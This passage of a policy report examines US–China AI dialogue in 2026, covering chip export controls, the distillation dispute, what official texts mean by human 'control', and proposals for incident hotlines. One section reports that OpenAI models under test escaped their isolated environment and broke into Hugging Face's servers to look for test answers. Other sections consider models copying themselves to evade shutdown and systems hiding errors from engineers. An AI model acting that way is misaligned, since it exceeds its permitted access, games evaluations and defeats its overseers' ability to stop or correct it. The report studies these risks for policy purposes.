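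But the loss is smaller than it would have been with the Soviet navy, because Chinese officers have often declined to answer in a crisis and Beijing has repeatedly suspended military talks over Taiwan. A channel run by economic officials might survive a dispute that shut down the military ones. The channel would be more useful if the unfinished military memorandum named it and required each side's command centre to receive and forward its messages.

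## Export controls and technology denial as obstacles to dialogue

The US Treasury leads the American side of the AI dialogue. Together with the National Security Council, it also wrote the rule of 16 November 2026 that further restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report. Critics of technology denial would say these two jobs conflict, because a government that denies technology to a rival on security grounds cannot credibly ask for safety cooperation through the same officials.

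Technology denial might prevent talks altogether, or it might only make them less useful. The Cold War and the past four years are both evidence against the first possibility. It is much harder to rule out that export controls have made talks less useful.

### How denial could obstruct talks

Lost trust is the most obvious problem. A government that has just lost access to a technology may see a request for safety talks as another attempt to hold it back. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists held after the May 2026 summit, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials at first treated the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. But they later began to worry that American companies would build powerful cyber tools, keep them from China and leave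 Chinese networks exposed. In this case, being denied the technology probably made China more interested in talking about safety.

Linkage means refusing to move forward on one subject without concessions on another. China could demand chips in return for discussing AI safety. Its threat to refuse talks is credible only if it can do without them. If China feared an escaped AI model as much as it wanted chips, refusing to talk would hurt China too.

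Each side may also fear that a safety exchange will reveal what it can do. If a Chinese company lost control of a model running on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, a useful warning to Washington would include where the model was running and how much computing power it had. American officials could use this information to cut the company off from that data centre, so the company would have a good reason to withhold the warning.

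### CoCom and arms control

The United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic technology from communist countries. *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991) traces CoCom to 1949, when the United States sought allied help with an explicit strategy of "technology denial". NATO relied on better weapons rather than matching the Soviet bloc's numbers, an advantage that lasted only while the Soviet Union lacked the underlying technology.

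*Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains how CoCom worked. Its members had no treaty and no legal obligation to follow its decisions. They kept lists of weapons, nuclear items and civilian goods with military uses, such as computers. Their representatives met weekly in Paris to consider exceptions, which needed unanimous approval.

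By one estimate, CoCom's embargo list contained 156 items in September 1969, two months before SALT opened, and 151 in September 1972, four months after Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first agreements. The superpowers therefore agreed to limit their missiles while the list barely changed. But CoCom was approving many more exceptions, whose value rose from $19 million in 1969 to $124 million in 1972. American exporters accounted for about half of the requests. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* likewise describes détente as a retreat from an almost total trade embargo, with controls on dual-use goods left in place.

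SALT is an imperfect test because communist countries were getting more Western technology during the negotiations. Nixon also practised linkage, using partial relief on non-strategic trade as leverage over Soviet behaviour. Congress went further in 1974 with the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which tied normal trade terms to freer emigration. Wallerstein and Snyder write that the amendment largely ended hopes of liberalising trade for the time being. The United States and the Soviet Union still signed SALT II in 1979.

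The 1980s are a better test because the controls were getting tighter. After the invasion of Afghanistan, CoCom's members agreed not to propose any exceptions for the Soviet Union. The Reagan administration, with Richard Perle as the main advocate, then restricted more technologies and gave the Pentagon a larger role in export licensing. In 1987 it emerged that a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg had illegally sold the Soviet Union an advanced machine tool. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn, and the scandal ended any serious prospect of looser controls under Reagan.

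That same year, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers and signed the INF Treaty. Perle, the official most closely identified with technology denial, had jointly led the American side in the final talks on the centres. His role is the clearest counterexample to the claim about "the same officials". But neither agreement required Moscow to trust him. The centres passed on messages in a fixed format, and Soviet inspectors could check American compliance with the treaty.

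An offer to share technology was much less credible. Reagan had promised to share missile defence research with the Soviet Union, and Gorbachev told him in May 1988 that he doubted it. According to the American record, the Reagan Library's *Moscow (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 2nd Session* (1988), Gorbachev pointed out that the United States would not even let inspectors check its warships for cruise missiles, and asked how anyone could believe it would open its laboratories. He did not mention the embargo, but its scale made his argument harder for the United States to answer.

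The White House's *First Expanded Bilateral Session with Chairman Gorbachev of the Soviet Union* (1989) records that in a single session at Malta in December 1989, President Bush offered to waive Jackson–Vanik, start trade negotiations and speed up the strategic arms talks. The Los Angeles Times' *Summit Trade Concessions to Have Little Effect, Experts Say* reported that Bush had granted practically everything Moscow wanted on trade except an end to the barriers on high technology. Georgi Arbatov, who directed Moscow's institute for American studies, still said that Washington had "stopped economic warfare". The general direction of relations seems to have mattered more to him than the remaining embargo.

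The CoCom embargo ended on 31 March 1994, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export control group that replaced CoCom. American and Russian laboratories had begun dozens of joint projects on warhead safety in 1993. So even cooperation in which specialists shared methods began before the embargo ended, though by then Russia was no longer an enemy.

CoCom's record should be less reassuring because its embargo differed from the chip controls in two ways. Its members withheld machine tools and computers while diplomats negotiated about missiles. The United States now withholds AI hardware while seeking talks about AI, so almost anything China says about its models could also reveal to Washington how well the controls are working. The Soviet Union had also been under embargo since the start of the Cold War, whereas Chinese companies bought the best American AI chips freely until 2022,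 and people usually resent losing something more than never having had it.

### The chip controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, along with the equipment and American expertise needed to make advanced chips there. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with slightly weaker versions for the Chinese market, and a year later the administration restricted those too. The second Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, then allowed them in July 2025. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200.

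According to DigiChina's forum, Beijing was still holding up H200 purchases in May 2026, even though Chinese AI companies wanted the computing power. Lee describes a dispute between officials who want faster development and security officials who fear dependence on American technology. Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies adds that buying Nvidia's chips would also tie Chinese AI to supply chains that run through Taiwan.

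The rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. It restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under American arms embargoes, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), relaying a CNN report. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Systems used by online retailers and social media companies are exempt.

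The administration was divided over chip sales. Earlier in November, Bessent had challenged the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in the White House Situation Room. Since the Treasury then helped write the rule, Bessent presumably favored stricter controls. If so, the American official most responsible for talking to China about AI safety also pushed to restrict China's access to AI chips.

### The distillation dispute

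Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a more capable one. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model to produce 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, uses this case to show how an expensive answer can be reused as training data. Distillation can partly make up for a shortage of chips, although it cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do.

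Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. On 23 April 2026, three weeks before Trump's trip to Beijing, the White House accused Chinese entities of distilling American models on an industrial scale (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

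Chinese officials gave a more measured answer in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some distillation could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. AsiaOne attributes this account to an American official, so the Chinese side might describe the conversation differently.

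On 8 September three American security agencies made the complaint public again. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, but acknowledged that the technique itself is legitimate. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

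The dispute also has a military side. Chinese military researchers have used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

The dispute could directly obstruct the exchange of testing practices that Bessent has proposed. An evaluator testing a model for dangerous abilities sends it thousands of difficult questions and saves the answers, much as someone distilling the model would. The three agencies advised American companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect malicious distillation. A Chinese safety team testing an American model through an ordinary account could therefore receive deliberately worse answers without knowing it, and misjudge the model. The two governments could avoid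 this by registering testers in advance, but American companies would then have to trust the testers not to reuse the answers they collected.

### The dates compared

| Date | American control, easing or accusation | State of talks |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips | China had already suspended some military talks over Taiwan |
| October 2023 | Tighter chip controls | Agreement in November to hold AI talks and resume military ones |
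| May 2024 | Existing controls remain | AI talks in Geneva, where China objects to them |
| July 2024 | Arms sales to Taiwan | China suspends nuclear talks |
| November–December 2024 | More chip controls on 2 December | Statement on nuclear launch on 16 November |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed | No AI talks |
| December 2025 | H200 sales allowed | Defence policy talks, but no AI talks |
| April–May 2026 | Distillation accusation on 23 April | Agreement in May to hold an AI dialogue |
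| September 2026 | Six Chinese companies named on 8 September | Agreement on an AI incident channel on 25 September |
| November 2026 | Rule on overseas data centres on 16 November | Presidents discuss AI on 19 November |

Tighter export controls have not stopped the US and China from talking. In 2023 and 2026 they reached agreements on AI within weeks of new controls or accusations. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that the two countries had agreed on the value of "minimum guardrails" for AI, though the presidents had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The timing is partly deliberate. The Korea Times notes that Trump often threatens or imposes technology restrictions before meeting Xi, so a new control may signal that talks are coming.

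The table cannot show what the talks would have achieved without the controls. The Geneva talks are the best evidence that denial does some harm, because American participants recall the Chinese delegation changing the subject from runaway AI to export controls. Denial may also have harmed the unannounced AI exchange of November 2026. American officials were preparing for a Chinese response to the new chip rule (Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026)). But neither government has publicly connected the rule to the exchange, which had been hard to schedule since the summer.

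There is little sign that safety talks have led to looser export controls. Trump approved H200 sales five months before the two governments agreed to an AI dialogue, and Shenzhen produced no breakthrough on chips. China has a stronger bargaining tool in rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. In September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and in October Beijing announced broad controls on rare earths. When Trump and Xi met in Busan later that month, both sides suspended these measures for a year. China has enough leverage over American industry that it has little need to offer or withhold safety talks to get chips.

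China has more often cited Taiwan when breaking off contact. It pointed to Nancy Pelosi's visit in August 2022 and to American arms sales in July and November 2024. It has complained constantly about chip controls but does not seem to have publicly given them as its reason for suspending any of the talks discussed here. The comparison is imperfect because stated reasons can be excuses, and because China suspended military and nuclear talks, whereas the AI dialogue lapsed in 2025 mainly for lack of American interest.

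China may also find it more tempting to tie talks to Taiwan than to chips. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Harding (2026) notes that after the Beijing summit Trump called arms sales to Taiwan a "very good negotiating chip", and warns that China could ask for delays in these sales in return for meetings with American officials. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said soon afterwards that American policy had not changed, but China now has some reason to test whether Trump would make such a trade.

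### Pretext, lead or separate tracks

The Chinese suspicion that safety is a pretext for technological barriers has some basis. In their advisory, the three American agencies described distillation as "threatening U.S. technological leadership". Protecting that leadership is a legitimate concern for a government, but it differs from preventing AI accidents, and Chinese officials can reasonably ask which concern explains a given restriction. The suspicion would be weaker if Washington sometimes asked for safety measures that burden American companies as much as Chinese ones.

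Some Americans argue that their country's lead in AI makes talks possible. Bessent came close to this in November when he called the lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A country that is behind has more to fear from the other's systems, and Lee's account of the Chinese reaction to Mythos supports this. But a lead also gives the country in front less reason to accept limits. When the United States was ahead in multiple-warhead missiles, Nixon and Kissinger chose not to make a serious offer to ban them. This suggests that an American lead could help start talks on AI while making Washington reluctant to agree to much.

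Others think controls and dialogue can proceed separately. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society argues in DigiChina's forum that Mythos should lead to guardrails, crisis channels and defensive cooperation, not only to more export controls. Triolo also suggests considering whether China could use such models to protect its own infrastructure. Such access would be hard to reconcile with the current controls, because a model that finds weaknesses in Chinese networks could find them in American ones too. A hotline is easier to separate from the controls, since it gives China no new technology.

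The two governments could also promise not to use anything sent through the AI incident channel to enforce export controls. Aviation authorities similarly give pilots limited protection from punishment for reporting their own mistakes. The promise would be easier to believe if the messages went to an office with no role in export controls. If the Treasury received them, it would have to disregard their contents whenever it helped write a chip rule.

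## Whether loss of control of frontier AI appears in official security dialogues

An office that received warnings about AI incidents would need to know what kind of incident the two governments meant. Official texts do little to clarify this, because many of them call for human "control" and officials use that word in at least three ways.

### Three meanings of control

In talks about weapons, "control" usually means that a person decides whether to fire. States use export controls to keep a technology from others. People who study frontier AI mostly use "control" to mean the ability to direct, correct or stop a system, so "loss of control" means losing that ability.

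Approval, control of access and steering can fail separately. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles needs no approval for each shot, but the captain can still steer it as long as the off switch works. A criminal who steals a model and uses it to attack a bank has defeated the developer's control of access but can still steer the model. Steering could also fail while approval and control of access remain intact, for example if an officer approves every strike that an AI system recommends, on a network no outsider has entered, while the system hides its errors from the engineers trying to correct it.

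All three meanings may appear in China's account of the September 2026 summit. Its line that "AI must be kept under human control" could apply to weapons or to a model that nobody can stop. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) also quotes the sentence before it, about jointly preventing "misuse and abuse", which is largely a matter of access.

Xi's public remarks that day lean slightly towards steering, since he spoke about developing AI rather than firing a weapon. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), he wanted to ensure that "the development of AI is always under human control". But a Chinese official might reasonably think he meant that the state should supervise AI companies.

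Bessent's phrases vary in the same way. His May 2026 aim of keeping models from non-state actors, discussed in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), is plainly about access. His November phrase about keeping human judgement "firmly in command" is less clear. The military words "judgement" and "command" suggest approval, but The Straits Times reports that he used them in the same sentence as testing advanced models before release, which suggests steering.

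"Loss of control" is not a precise term in Chinese either. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) finds no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. Authors generally treat it as the opposite of control, so anything short of their chosen standard of control counts as losing it. By that standard, a drone that fired without an officer's approval would be a case of loss of control even if it did exactly what its designers intended. It would not be one under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

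### The texts in date order

The table classifies the main texts by these meanings. "Named" means the text describes people losing the ability to direct or stop AI. "Implied" means the wording would cover this but doesn't mention it.

| Date | Forum | Who spoke | Wording or subject | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Security Council | Zhang Jun, China | AI as a "runaway wild horse" | Steering, named |
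| November 2023 | Bletchley summit (not a security forum) | 28 countries and the EU | "unintended issues of control" | Steering, named |
| November 2023 | Woodside summit | White House | "risks of advanced AI systems" | Steering, implied |
| December 2023 | General Assembly, autonomous weapons | Member states | Arms races, spread to non-state actors | Access |
| May 2024 | US–China talks in Geneva | Both delegations | Misuse; American restrictions | Access |
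| September 2024 | REAIM, Seoul | About 60 states | "human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions | Approval |
| November 2024 | Lima summit | Biden and Xi | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Approval |
| December 2024 | Security Council | António Guterres, UN | The "black box" of an algorithm | Approval |
| September 2025 | Security Council | Yoshua Bengio, invited expert | Losing control of misaligned AI | Steering, named |
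| December 2025 | US–China defence policy talks | Pentagon | No mention of AI | None |
| December 2025 | Geneva weapons talks | Chair's draft | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Approval; some steering |
| February 2026 | REAIM, A Coruña | 35 states | Human responsibility for weapons | Approval |
| May 2026 | Beijing summit | Bessent | Keeping models from non-state actors | Access |
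| June 2026 | UN meeting in Geneva | Shen Jian, China | Weapons under human control | Approval |
| September 2026 | Washington summit | China's account | "AI must be kept under human control" | Any of the three |
| September 2026 | Washington summit | Both governments' lists of results | A channel for AI (or SI) incidents | Steering, implied |
| November 2026 | US–China military working group and maritime talks | Both militaries | No mention of AI | None |
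| 10 November 2026 | Speech in New York | Bessent | Human judgement "firmly in command" | Approval or steering |
| 20 November 2026 | Television interview on the Shenzhen summit | Bessent | No major operation "without a human being involved" | Approval |

### The Security Council

The United Nations Security Council has held three main meetings on AI. Britain chaired the first, in July 2023. Secretary-General António Guterres told members that AI's creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that AI could cause human extinction. Zhang Jun, China's ambassador, wanted to prevent AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse" and said people must be able to halt it at a critical moment.

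This was a clear statement about keeping AI under human control, made by a Chinese diplomat at the UN Security Council. The American speaker, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, talked more about governments using AI to repress people. Ten months later, Chinese officials in Geneva reportedly dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic.

The United States chaired the second meeting, in December 2024. Speaking about military decisions, Guterres said that humanity must never leave its fate to the "black box" of an algorithm. One of the two outside experts was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent sceptic about loss of control. He thinks people who expect AI to take over are projecting human behaviour onto machines.

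At the third meeting, in September 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned of losing control of misaligned systems. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, wanted AI to remain under human control but connected this to weapons that operate without human intervention. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control" over AI, by which he meant regulation. Because the speakers meant different things by "control", the debate could hardly settle what humans should control.

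The Council adopted no text on AI at any of these meetings. Scientists named loss of control most directly, but they could not commit a government to anything. Zhang was the main diplomat who also named it directly.

### The summits and the General Assembly

Britain also hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both endorsed its declaration, which warned of risks from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The meeting was about technology, and China sent a vice minister of science and technology. The American account of the Woodside summit two weeks later was less specific than the declaration.

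The General Assembly deals with civilian and military AI separately, which makes loss of control hard to place. Its March 2024 resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, led by the United States, covers only non-military systems, as does the international scientific panel on AI that it set up in August 2025. Separate resolutions, handled mostly by different diplomats, cover autonomous weapons and military AI. If a commercial model escaped from a company's data centre and began attacking foreign networks, it would fall under the civilian texts until some government treated the attack as a military matter.

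The REAIM documents are mainly about approval and responsibility. A few military texts do address control over a system's behavior, but only for individual weapons. The Geneva draft and the American declaration, for example, both call for a way to deactivate a system. This rule is sensible for a drone with a faulty sensor, but it assumes that deactivation will work. People who worry about loss of control doubt that, because a capable model might copy itself elsewhere before anyone shut it down.

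### Between Washington and Beijing

The Lima statement of 2024 is the only text in which the United States and China used identical words about control, and it concerns human approval of the use of nuclear weapons. They have avoided such specific language in their 2026 talks. Before the New York meeting in September, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, Bessent described the United States as open to discussing "shared risks". That phrase could have meant almost anything.

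The proposal for an incident channel that weekend was more concrete. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent kept chip export controls out of it.

The incident channel is the closest the two governments have come to addressing loss of control in a bilateral text. A model that had escaped its developer's control would surely qualify as a serious incident. But so might a stolen model or one that criminals had used for a cyberattack, and those are failures to control who has access to a model. Until the governments define an incident, the channel covers loss of control only by implication.

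Trump's remarks suggest that loss of control was not his focus. A few hours before meeting Xi, he wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Prosecutors can charge someone who misuses a model, or a company that was careless with one, but they cannot deter the model itself. Stan also notes that earlier that month Trump had called fears about AI a hoax.

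In China's account of the White House meeting, however, Trump told Xi that "AI concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning, so this depends on the Chinese version. Even if Trump used those words, he could have meant jobs or economic growth as easily as danger.

### What Chinese officials say at home

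Chinese officials discuss loss of control more openly at home than the bilateral texts suggest. In September 2024, a national standards committee guided by the internet regulator published China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and try "to seize control from humans". A second version in September 2025 made preventing loss of control one of its principles, but also used the term for the wrong people gaining access to knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The internet regulator had sent someone to the Geneva talks four months before the first version appeared, so at least one agency in the Chinese delegation was probably already working on the subject.

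China's leaders now use the term too. At a conference in Dalian in June 2026, Premier Li Qiang warned that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), an automated summary. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) reports that Xi, speaking at the World AI Conference on 17 July, called for timely improvements to measures against loss of control. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, a more hopeful image than Zhang's wild horse of 2023.

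*加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, a People's Daily essay by Zhang Hongshi (2026), includes a longer passage of the same speech. Xi wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and ensure that AI "always" remained under human control. Here "human control" is more likely to include steering than it was in the White House account, because Xi also mentioned loss of control and risks that arise within AI itself. Zhang, who heads a provincial academy of social sciences, lists systems going out of control among the dangers to public safety. He proposes sharing risk information and working with other countries on emergency response, provided that China protects its security and development interests.

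A week after Xi's speech, the website of the Communist Party journal Qiushi published a commentary by Zhong Yan (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, about an OpenAI test of how well two of the company's models could find and exploit security flaws. The researchers had relaxed the models' safety restrictions but given them no direct internet access. The models escaped their isolated environment, guessed that the model-sharing company Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers to look. Zhong compares them to a student who leaves the exam room to search the teacher's desk for the answers.

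OpenAI traced the incident to its models within days, and Zhong does not suggest that the company had trouble stopping them. The case therefore falls short of loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, although steering clearly failed for a while. Zhong says a growing number of people regard loss of control as a real risk, and cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that humans lose control completely. Zhong also blames the incident on America's market-driven approach to AI. This is a convenient way for a Chinese official to raise loss of control, since the example embarrasses only the United States, but American officials may hear it as propaganda.

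### The Ministry of State Security and the arms control diplomats

The people most likely to use a security channel are more guarded. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, runs China's main civilian intelligence agency. He published an article on AI in the magazine China Cyberspace in September 2026, less than two weeks before Xi went to Washington. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) quotes its opening, which calls AI the main battlefield of global technological competition.

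JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) sets out his six risks:

- hostile forces using deepfakes and automated accounts to undermine China's political system;
- AI that finds and exploits software flaws, with Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples;
- espionage and leaks, including Chinese users who put sensitive data into foreign AI products;
- countries with a technological lead using export restrictions to hold others back;
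- bias, misuse of personal data and laws that cannot keep up;
- changes in warfare, where AI is becoming a "key role" and no longer a supporting one.

Loss of control is not one of the six. Chen comes closest when he warns that outsiders could remotely take over the permissions of open-source AI agents, and that automated decisions make it hard to assign responsibility. In the first case, though, the danger is a person taking control of the system. That focus is unsurprising from a minister responsible for counterintelligence. In April he had similarly described military AI as a front in the rivalry between great powers, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026).

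Chen's article suggests that if his ministry's officials talked to Americans about AI, they would be more comfortable starting with cyberattacks, where he already treats American models as a danger to China. The article does not show that the ministry ignores loss of control. Discussing AI agents that attack networks on their own, as OpenAI's models did, would be a natural way to move from cyberattacks to loss of control.

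Ambassador Shen Jian, who represents China in disarmament talks, also focused on weapons. He told a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026 that military AI could affect strategic stability and increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation, and that weapons should remain under human control. AsiaOne reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons and missiles, is formally responsible for AI. The US government has no single equivalent. The Chinese arrangement should make it easier to find someone to talk to, but a department that works on weapons will tend to take "control" to mean human approval of their use.

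Within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, China's premier, Li, and president, Xi, spoke about AI getting out of control, while its disarmament ambassador, Shen, spoke about weapons. They do not necessarily disagree, since Li and Xi were addressing conferences on the economy and technology and Shen was addressing arms negotiators.

### The Pentagon's committee

The American armed forces do have an official body that could study loss of control. The defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee on AI more advanced than any current system. This includes artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs were to lead the committee, which is unusually senior leadership for a committee on future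 technology.

Congress asked the committee to forecast how such systems might develop, assess what China and other adversaries are doing, and propose a policy for adopting the systems, governing them and reducing their risks. Its report is due in early 2027. The mandate is broad enough to cover loss of control, because a serious policy for adopting such systems must address whether officers could still stop them. But it also encourages the committee to treat the development of advanced AI as a race, and it gives the committee no role in talking to China.

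The committee still matters for a security channel because its work could give American officers an official position on loss of control to take abroad. They now have an agreed position on approving the use of weapons, but much less to say about an AI system that resists correction. Their president's remarks about a hoax may make it harder to develop a position on loss of control in public.

### What public accounts leave out

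Governments write readouts to show that a meeting went well and that they defended their own interests, so they have little reason to mention subjects on which the two sides disagreed. The Americans raised loss of control of AI at the 2024 Geneva talks, but neither side's public account mentioned it.

A single readout that doesn't mention loss of control is weak evidence that officials didn't discuss it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is an even chance that officials will discuss it at a meeting, and that when they do, the readout mentions it 30 per cent of the time. In 100 meetings, they would discuss it in 50, and 35 of those meetings would have readouts that don't mention it. The 50 meetings where nobody raised it would also have readouts that don't mention it. Officials would therefore have discussed it in 35 of these 85 meetings, so the lack of a mention lowers the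 chance that they discussed it only from 50 to about 41 per cent.

Loss of control probably did not come up in the military talks, which were about crisis communication and encounters between ships and aircraft. It may have come up in the talks between Bessent and He, because the proposal for an incident channel must have led someone to ask what counted as an incident.

Public accounts can also make an agreement look firmer than it is, as Bessent's may have done after Shenzhen. In Track 2 talks in April 2026, Kelly and colleagues discussed loss of control by name with Chinese experts, including layered monitoring and the use of AI to help oversee AI. These talks were far more specific than any of the official texts, but they show only what people are willing to say when they do not speak for a government.

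## Whether security officials can raise misalignment with a rival

Steven Kelly and Mark Beall had both left government before they raised loss of control in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026. Serving officials would find the subject harder to discuss, because the most useful examples might be failures of their own systems. Several proposals would give them a procedure for doing so.

### Rules for autonomous vehicles

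In January 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in a paper for CNAS. Like the Incidents at Sea Agreement, it would set rules for how military vehicles behave near a rival's forces, but it would apply to autonomous vehicles. Governments would share information about deployments in disputed areas, and officers could consult each other, possibly over a hotline.

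Horowitz and Scharre worry that an uncrewed vehicle without a radio link might carry on after its government wants it to stop. If it opened fire, the other side could not tell whether anyone had ordered it to. They compare this with the Battle of New Orleans, where armies fought because they had not yet heard that their governments had made peace. An officer would recognise this as a problem of command, and it is close to misalignment, since the machine is doing something nobody in its chain of command wants. This is probably the easiest way for soldiers to raise misalignment, because it does not require anyone to believe that AI might take over the world.

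The best rules would be self-enforcing. If every country programmed its autonomous ships to return fire but never to shoot first, none of those ships would start a fight, and shooting at one would be foolish. Countries could also check each other's compliance by watching what the ships did, without seeing their code.

Rules fail when breaking them brings an advantage. The old law of naval warfare required submarines to surface before attacking merchant ships, which exposed them to gunfire, and in the First World War crews stopped doing it. An AI agent inside another country's computer network would be in much the same position, because it works only while hidden.

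The idea has had modest support since. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether such an agreement was feasible. One participant in the resulting workshop thought experts had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all previous years. CNAS (2024) then proposed confidence-building measures for American and Chinese uncrewed systems. Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel in the PLA, had suggested something similar in February 2020, also citing the naval agreement. The two governments have not negotiated such an agreement.

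### Red lines, a hotline and a habit of talking

The September 2026 proposals cover networks as well as vehicles. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) pairs an American paper by Melanie Sisson with a Chinese one by Tianjiao Jiang. Sisson and Jiang both took part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which began in October 2019, according to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

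Sisson's rule that only humans may start AI-enabled cyberattacks would protect strategically important infrastructure as well as nuclear command systems. According to AsiaOne's summary of the reasoning, an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country it hit might not know which had happened. Jiang's ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems comes with protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

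Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. A government could use the hotline to tell its rival that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last message is probably the most useful, because it may be all that anyone knows in the first hour.

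Neither government has publicly endorsed the two papers. The papers' red lines would bind officers, but a misaligned agent could cross one without any officer deciding to. The red lines would still help after such an attack, because a government that had already forbidden it could more plausibly call it an accident. Perry World House suggests that agreement may be easier to reach on AI and nuclear weapons than on other AI issues, which is a reason to start with the nuclear red lines.

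Kelly's employer, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) in California, puts more weight on practice. Just after the September summit, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) urged Washington and Beijing to develop "a habit of talking". In November, *Lost Signals* (Murphy, 2026) asked whether leaders could still trust their nuclear hotlines when they needed them, and recommended political and technical improvements.

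Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, describe what such a habit might look like. They propose a standing body with four jobs:

- agreeing on definitions of AI risks and incidents;
- routinely sharing information about risks, incidents and domestic rules;
- setting procedures for notifying each other;
- reviewing incidents afterwards.

Engineers, companies and cybersecurity staff would join the proposed body's working groups, while existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world. The body is modelled on the US–China maritime consultations, which began in 1998 and have continued, with interruptions, for nearly three decades. Those consultations were little help on the day of the 2001 aircraft collision, so the proposed body would be better suited to work on definitions and reviews than to emergencies.

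### How expert talks reach officials

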